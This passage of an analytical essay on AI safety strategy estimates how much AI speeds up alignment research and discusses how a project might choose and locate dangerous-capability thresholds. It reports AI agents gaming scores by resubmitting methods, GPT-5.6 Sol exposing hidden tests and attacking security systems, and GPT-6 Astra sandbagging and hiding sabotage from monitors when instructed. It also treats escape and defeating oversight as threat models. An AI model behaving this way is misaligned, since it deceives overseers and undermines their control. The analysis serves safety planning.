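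Critics of Bostrom's ethics can still accept his claim that a year of research achieves the most soon after AGI arrives, because that claim does not depend on whose interests count. It depends on the rates at which he assumes research reduces risk in each phase. He gives reasons for expecting a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns, but he cites no measurements of either. Some results are sensitive to these rates. With AGI available today and a 50% chance of failure, assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year in Phase 2c instead of 5% lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 4.1.

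## Estimating how much near-human AI speeds up alignment research

The calculation assumed that AI doubles the pace of alignment research at today's level and multiplies it by ten near the threshold. Both figures were invented. Researchers have measured how much AI speeds up programming, and in 2026 they began to test what it can do in alignment research. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a thirteenfold speedup, partly because the studies measured different things.

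### A task, a researcher and a field

The calculation requires the speedup of the whole field, which measures how much faster knowledge advances with AI than without it. This differs from a task speedup, which measures how much faster one piece of work gets done, and from a researcher's speedup, which measures how much more one person gets done overall.

Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and does not help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes

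1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. Even if AI did the 60% instantly, the other 40 hours would limit the speedup to 2.5.

The formula assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, but people tend to do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) shows that if they divide their time well, the increase in the value of their work lies between the speedup on the tasks they used to do and the speedup on the tasks they do now. In METR's example, an engineer spends half the day on documents and half on code, both before and after AI doubles the speed of coding. The speedup is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, so the value of the engineer's work rises by between 33% and 50%.

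In the 60% example, the speedup on the old tasks is 2.2. If the researcher still spends 60% of their hours on the work that AI speeds up, the speedup on the new tasks is 6.4. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model in which one kind of work can partly replace another, gives a gain in value of 10^0.6, or about 4. The true gain could be much lower if the extra work is worth little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster.

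A field also needs computing power for its experiments. Kwa (2026), of METR, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, speeding up researchers 2.2 times speeds up the field 1.5 times, and speeding them up 4 times speeds it up 2.1 times. AI that does most of the tasks ten times faster might therefore only double the field's pace.

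### Trials and surveys of programmers

In METR's best-known trial, run in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result comes from tools that are long out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

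METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

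METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

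The thirteenfold figure comes from METR (2026), which used transcripts of seven of its employees' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much time it saved them in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since people choose to use the agent for the work it does best.

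These studies suggest that the AI tools of early 2026 less than doubled the value of programmers' work, though the evidence is weak. None of the studies covered alignment research specifically.

### Alignment work that a program can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI directly on alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They chose ten known failures that could already be measured with public benchmarks, including deception, agreeing with users to flatter them, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

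For each failure, Claude Opus 4.8 agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks and scored the method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall, and the program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

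The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the training chips, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

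The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general ability intact. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to pass the best human idea. Chen and colleagues see the experiment as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

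Most of the agents' methods came from the existing literature. For example, 98% of their methods against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, much as earlier researchers had done. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, which suggests that a researcher's suggestion adds little when there are good benchmarks and a large literature. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

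In a second experiment, the agent had to align a model slightly stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only these ten failures.

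In an earlier experiment of this kind, run by Wen and colleagues in 2026, agents improved a method for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the experiments in which agents outperformed people, and points out that a program could score the result.

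### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when no such score exists. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training data.

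An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the question from each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, debugging chip environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also impressed the reviewers with their reading of the literature, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own.

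The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas would work. One then treated the failure of a few methods as evidence that no method would work. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents added caveats rather than changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

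Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have since appeared, but METR's November tests, in which newer models designed no useful evaluations, suggest that the weakness persists.

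Chen and colleagues also used Opus 4.8, so the same model could outdo safety researchers at improving a set of scores but fail at research that required it to choose its own direction. An estimate of the speedup therefore depends on how much of alignment research is of each kind.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude's share of that code rose from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code to more than 80% now.

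Kwa used these figures to estimate how much faster researchers work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and eight times as much code is eight times as useful, the Cobb-Douglas function gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code. If AI-written code is also about 1.8 times as long to do the same thing, the speedup falls to roughly 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

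In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent gave a higher figure, reporting four times as much output with AI. But the company said in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. These figures are compatible because progress also depends on computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, a researcher speedup of 2.8 would make AI research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require a researcher speedup of 3.5.

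Anthropic's finding may already be out of date, since METR estimated in its October assessment that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before.

In a September 2026 post introducing its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% took people no time and AI did not help with the rest, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI helps with much of the rest, so the index does not convert directly into a speedup.

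OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. The company's post, *Research acceleration*, describes how its researchers use coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, says these agents became common at OpenAI in 2026, as they did almost everywhere else. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

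### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the capabilities loop, in which AI helps to build stronger AI, can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of training methods;
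2. how much a 1% increase in AI capability adds to research effort;
3. how much a 1% improvement in training efficiency adds to capability.

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress keeps speeding up. If it is less than 1, the acceleration fades.

Using Epoch's index to measure capability, they calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since the first coding agents, based on engineers' reports of their own gains. By these estimates the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they think it has been getting stronger.

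The estimate could easily be wrong. Published figures for the yearly gain in AI training efficiency range from 1.5 to 10 times, partly because they cover different model sizes and stages of training, and laboratories do not disclose how much computing power their AI researchers use. Two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The least certain quantity is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress.

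They also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising whatever is easy to check and only slowly better at anything else. This would speed up a project's progress towards the danger level more than its progress on alignment. A project that holds its general capability fixed stops the feedback loop, because it does not use its better methods to train stronger general models.

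The 9% also gives a crude estimate of how the speedup changes with capability. In the earlier example, a project goes from 166 to 178 on Epoch's index before it holds. A 9% gain per point, compounded over those 12 points, would make AI research about 2.8 times as productive as it is today. At the 15% threshold, it would be 5.4 times as productive.

### Which parts of alignment research go faster

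| Part of the work | Help from AI in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Large | Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering |
| Surveying the literature | Large | The reviewers were impressed by it |
| Searching known methods for the best score | Large | Chen and colleagues' agents beat one-shot human ideas |
| Designing new evaluations | Little so far | METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful |
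| Choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches | Little | Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents committed too early |
| Conceptual work | Probably little, but nobody has measured it | Experts disagree about what counts as good work |
| Judging results | Some | AI reviewers found real faults, but the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts |

The last row is hard to interpret. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the stricter AI reviewers could have recognised a good one.

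Carlsmith adds that AI may stay weak at alignment research for longer than at other work because the field is young, with few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts to give feedback. A project could try to correct this with targeted training, but today's systems have had little of it.

Computing power is one of two limits that would remain even if AI became good at every row of the table. Under Greenblatt's rule, ten times as much research labour gives only 3.5 times the progress if the number of chips stays the same. Chen and colleagues avoided this limit because each of their experiments needed only half an hour on one chip. But they warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and studying those would need many long runs. A project that stops training stronger general models would have more chips for alignment experiments, but this would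 help an early stop and a hold equally.

The other limit is human checking. If checking a result takes people a tenth as long as producing it once did, the same people can check at most ten times their old output, however fast the AI works. If it takes a fifth as long, the limit is five times. Better AI may not reduce the checking by much. METR (2026) warns that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, with each failure taking a person longer to sort out.

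Carlsmith suggests that the research could continue while people review it, with reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem. Work would then no longer wait for review, but an unnoticed mistake could spread to everything built on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail even without sabotage, because important parts of it are hard to supervise. People and AI systems could miss the same critical errors and become wrongly confident that a new system is safe.

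In the calculation, the time people spend checking lowers the research speedup, and the errors they miss lower the trusted share.

### A range for the calculation

If 40% to 50% of alignment research is coding and experiments, and today's AI makes that work 4.4 to 8 times as productive but doesn't help with the rest, the speedup per researcher is between 1.4 (with a fixed mix of work) and 2.8 (if researchers can shift to the faster work). The 8 is Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, and the 4.4 is that figure corrected for longer code. With limited computing power, the speedup for the field is 1.2 to 1.8.

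A reasonable range for today's speedup is therefore 1.2 to 2, with 1.5 as a middle value. The top is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall pace. Models released since the middle of 2026 would push the estimate up, but alignment research probably depends more on judgement than capability research does.

There is no direct evidence for near-human systems, so the estimate rests on assumptions about how much of the work they could do. The table assumes that AI does its share 30 times as fast as people, by working around the clock in many copies, and does not speed up the rest. The last two columns also assume that researchers do more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

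| Share that AI does | Fixed mix, enough chips | Fixed mix, limited chips | Shifting mix, enough chips | Shifting mix, limited chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 2.3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 3.1 | 21 | 5.4 |

If the mix of tasks stays fixed, it matters little whether AI speeds up its share of the work 30-fold or 100-fold. With an 80% share, the overall speedup would rise only from 4.4 to 4.8.

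A range of 2 to 8 covers most of the table, and 4 is a reasonable middle value. Extrapolating from Cunningham and colleagues' 9% gives a similar answer, since multiplying today's speedup of 1.2 to 2 by 2.8 gives 3.4 to 5.6. The two highest figures in the table, 15 and 21, assume plenty of chips and that many extra experiments can make up for a lack of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments, but these did not make up for asking the wrong questions.

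The tenfold speedup in the earlier example is therefore optimistic. With a fixed mix of work and enough chips, it would require AI to do about 93% of alignment research 30 times as fast as people. People would do only the remaining 7% of their old work, choosing questions and checking answers. AI would then be close to replacing the researchers, but near-human systems by definition do not surpass the best of them.

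If the speedup is 1.5 today and 4 near the threshold, and everything else in the ten-year example stays the same, the chance of coming through safely is 79% with ten years near the threshold (originally 89%) and 74% with ten early years (originally 79%). If the speedup near the threshold is only 2, a year there produces about as much trusted research as a year at today's level, so the project takes on the extra danger for no benefit.

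## Choosing which dangerous capability sets the stopping point

An AI system's abilities become dangerous at different points. A system might be able to break into well-defended computer networks long before it could mislead the people supervising it. A project that wants to hold just below the danger has to decide which ability to watch. The binding capability is the one whose dangerous-capability threshold the project would reach first, given its safeguards, if it kept making its systems more capable.

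### Five candidates

| Ability | Path to catastrophe | If the systems stay inside the project | How well people can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attackers take over military or industrial systems | Outside misuse disappears, but a system could still attack the project's own network | Well, by letting it attack real software in a closed environment |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Someone makes a weapon that kills millions | Mostly disappears, apart from insiders and thieves | Partly, because testers measure knowledge and planning without making a weapon |
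| Automating AI research | Capability rises faster than people can notice new dangers | Remains | Partly, because the pace of progress shows only afterwards |
| Defeating oversight or escaping | A system sabotages safety work or runs where nobody can stop it | Remains | Poorly, because the system may hide the ability |
| Mass persuasion | A few people, or a system, turn the public against its own interests | The public is out of reach, but the staff and board are not | Partly, because nobody can safely test the extreme cases |

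Companies that sell access to their systems worry a great deal about the first two rows, because any customer might be an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyberattack requests in tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failing on 8.5% of such prompts is serious for a product with a huge number of users, but it would matter much less in a project where a few hundred vetted researchers use the system.

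Keeping a model internal does not prevent dangers that can arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several of these. A thief could steal the model, its developers could misuse it, or it could copy itself to outside computers or manipulate its overseers. OpenAI similarly distinguishes malicious users from a model that takes harmful actions by itself, and notes that the second danger also applies during development.

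Cyberattack ability still matters to a project with no rivals or outside users, mainly because a model could use it to escape. One concern in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a model might get around the closed environments and monitoring that contain it, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.

Automating AI research is hard to use as the stopping point, because a system that can do it can also speed up alignment research. A project that refused to build one would lose much of its reason for holding near the threshold. But holding there already rules out the system's most dangerous use, which is building stronger successors that people do not understand. The ability then becomes dangerous only if an insider or a misaligned system gets around the freeze, and preventing that depends on oversight.

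For a project that keeps its systems in-house and guards them well, defeating oversight is therefore the capability that most plausibly sets the stopping point. It is also the hardest of the five to test for.

### OpenAI's lines and what happened at them

OpenAI formally tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible and measurable way it could lead to severe harm that was not possible without advanced AI, and if that harm would be immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

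Each tracked ability has two levels. At High, the company must have safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

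OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. In the earlier version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a harmful belief. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

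The *Preparedness Framework* lists undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) as research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not given High and Critical levels. It therefore sets no stopping point for undermining safeguards, the ability most likely to limit a race-free project.

Cyber was the first area in which OpenAI reached the Critical level. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that its models appeared to have crossed that line already. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the level on 1 September, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the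 computer running it.

For Critical models, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had not written that standard in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, limiting access to the most advanced cyber features.

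Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the instruction. It stopped some of the work, strengthened its safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also wrote the standard and decided that the model met it. The threshold was supposed to halt development, but it delayed parts of it by a few weeks. In November, OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The model had helped develop attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. By then, the Critical rating mostly determined who could use a model.

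A capability threshold can also be set too high. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even the High level for cyberattacks required a model to automate attacks, although AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before that. The critic also said the Critical level seemed extremely high.

With Astra, OpenAI also lost some of its ability to monitor its model, a change that no line covered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, sometimes hid sabotage from the internal monitoring, and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These tests show what Astra could do when instructed, and in ordinary tests it broke safety rules less often than Sol. For a project without outside users, though,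 this loss of visibility is probably more important than the cyber result that made the headlines.

### Two companies, two lines for AI research

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separate levels for weapons. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. For a project without rivals, both levels matter mainly if an insider misuses the system or someone steals it.

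Anthropic's test for AI research is whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that about 80% of that acceleration came from AI, a share METR considers very uncertain. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The ends of METR's confidence interval would give 1.4 and 2.4, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its line.

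People who have looked closely disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

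OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for the same ability much higher. One way AI could cross it is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A 1.9-fold acceleration would be right at Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's. Neither company has shown that its threshold is the point where people lose control.

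Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Its framework also covers models that might undermine human control, so it comes closer than OpenAI's tracked categories to what a project without rivals needs.

Rivals have also affected companies' safety rules. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. A project without rivals has no reason for either exception and could adopt the stricter rule.

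Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, not because a line had been crossed. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Like a rising ceiling, the wait would give people time to study each new model, but they would still have to decide where to stop.

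### Lines for a coordinated halt

Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, would ban AI development that escapes human oversight, but it does not try to define every dangerous practice in advance. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, explains that researchers in all participating countries would see one another's work and agree to ban practices that worried them. Rules could then be vaguer, because informed outsiders would notice when a company violated the spirit of the rules.

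According to a post by a METR employee, researchers at competing companies would be the best watchdogs because they have the expertise and an incentive to complain. A project without rivals would not have these watchdogs, so it would have to bring in outside critics.

Other proposals cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, well below common estimates for GPT-4. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a much milder precedent, President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report plans for runs above 10^26 operations.

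Inspectors can check computing power without seeing the model, so a cap on it is useful when countries do not trust one another. But capability can still grow under a fixed cap. Training methods improve, and after three years at the published rates of 1.5 to 10 times a year, a run at the cap would accomplish as much as one 3.4 to 1,000 times larger does today. A treaty would therefore have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that reasoning models had made this possible with less training than before.

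Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to trigger testing by effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for better methods. In 2025, OpenAI retested its models after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

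A project that can test its own models does not need to guess their abilities from computing power. It could still cap computing power in case the tests miss something.

### Why the first line crossed may not bind

Suppose, using invented numbers on Epoch's index, that outsiders could use AI to cause a catastrophic cyberattack at 165 and to help make a new biological weapon at 172, and that AI could defeat the project's own monitoring at 180. A company that offers its systems to everyone has to stop before 165 or find safeguards that work against determined attackers. A project that uses its systems only internally can pass the first two levels and hold at 178.

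If the project then discovers that a foreign intelligence service can steal its models, the outside dangers return and it is 13 points above the threshold. The capability that sets the stopping point depends on the project's safeguards, so the project has to choose again when they change.

Dangerous capabilities emerged in a similar order in 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity in September, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released later, reached only High in AI self-improvement. A project that stopped at the first Critical rating would have stopped then, but one willing to cross thresholds when it could contain the danger would have continued, mainly checking whether its monitors still worked.

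Someone who distrusts tests of oversight has a good reason to let cyber ability set the stopping point anyway. Cyber ability can be measured, and a system that cannot break out of well-protected computers is much easier to contain. On that view, a project in late 2026 should hold below Astra, at about the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol behaved worse in OpenAI's simulations without production safeguards, where it tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra did so in none. Going back to a weaker model reduces capability but may make misbehavior more likely, so the project would have to retrain the weaker model with Astra's better methods.

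### A procedure for choosing

A project could make the choice in five steps:

1. It lists each path to catastrophe and asks whether the path still exists when only vetted staff can use the systems.
2. It tests its safeguards against each remaining path, including theft and misuse by its own leaders.
3. It names one binding capability, which for a well-guarded internal project would usually be defeating oversight or escaping.
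4. It picks several measurable abilities that should appear earlier, such as hacking out of closed environments, hiding sabotage from monitors, underperforming on purpose and speeding up AI research.
5. It decides in advance what each warning triggers, from extra tests to a full stop.

A single binding threshold keeps the decision clear, since a project that stopped at every threshold would stop at whichever company's definition was strictest. The project also watches for early warnings because a system's ability to defeat oversight is hard to observe directly. If several warnings appear at once, the project should stop even if nobody has shown that a system has this ability. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise recommends that staff report a capability well before it reaches the level that triggers a pause.

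The people who want the next model should not make the final decision about whether it is safe. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. In August 2026 the company dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

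Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority over new training runs and over wider permissions for AI systems. A separate team would estimate the risks, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. These checks matter even more without rivals, because there would be no competitor to expose a project that ignored its own warnings.

The board should also control changes to the stopping line. Eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical model, it announced it would revise its framework. The revision may well be an improvement, but a project should not let its managers move the line as they approach it.

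## Locating the threshold and leaving a margin

Once a project has chosen the capability that sets its stopping point, it needs to know at what level that capability becomes dangerous and what level its own systems have reached, but it can only estimate both. The margin is the distance between its best estimate of the threshold and the highest level it allows. The less reliable the estimates, the larger the margin has to be. Underestimating a system's capability is the dangerous error, because the project can then pass the threshold while believing it is still below.

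### Tests run out of hard tasks

METR says its time horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours because it has few tasks that long. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. In February 2026, weeks after enlarging its task set, METR (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated".

The limits became obvious in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

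| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This approach was reasonable for Sol, but a project close to the threshold needs to detect a model that departs from the trend.

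A rule of thumb that Naam cites shows roughly how large the uncertainty is. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon went with a gain of about five points on Epoch's index. If the same holds for the 50% horizon, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours corresponds to about 23 points, which is more than the 14 points between the current level of the project in the earlier example and dangerous capability.

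Even when models don't cheat, their measured horizons are imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis without treating its estimates of how long each task takes people as exact. Some of those times come from only a few attempts, and some are guesses because nobody finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from one another, each model's horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low, which is about six index points in either direction.

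METR's November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Ability that the test setup hides

Elicitation means getting a system to show its full ability by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass tasks to a model and manage its memory. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and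 Astra scored up to 99.9% with it, at a lower cost.

The gap was even wider at Astra's "low" reasoning effort setting, where it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the other. ARC Prize has a good reason to use the Standard harness, which is to compare developers on equal terms, but a project that wants to know whether its own system is dangerous needs the higher score.

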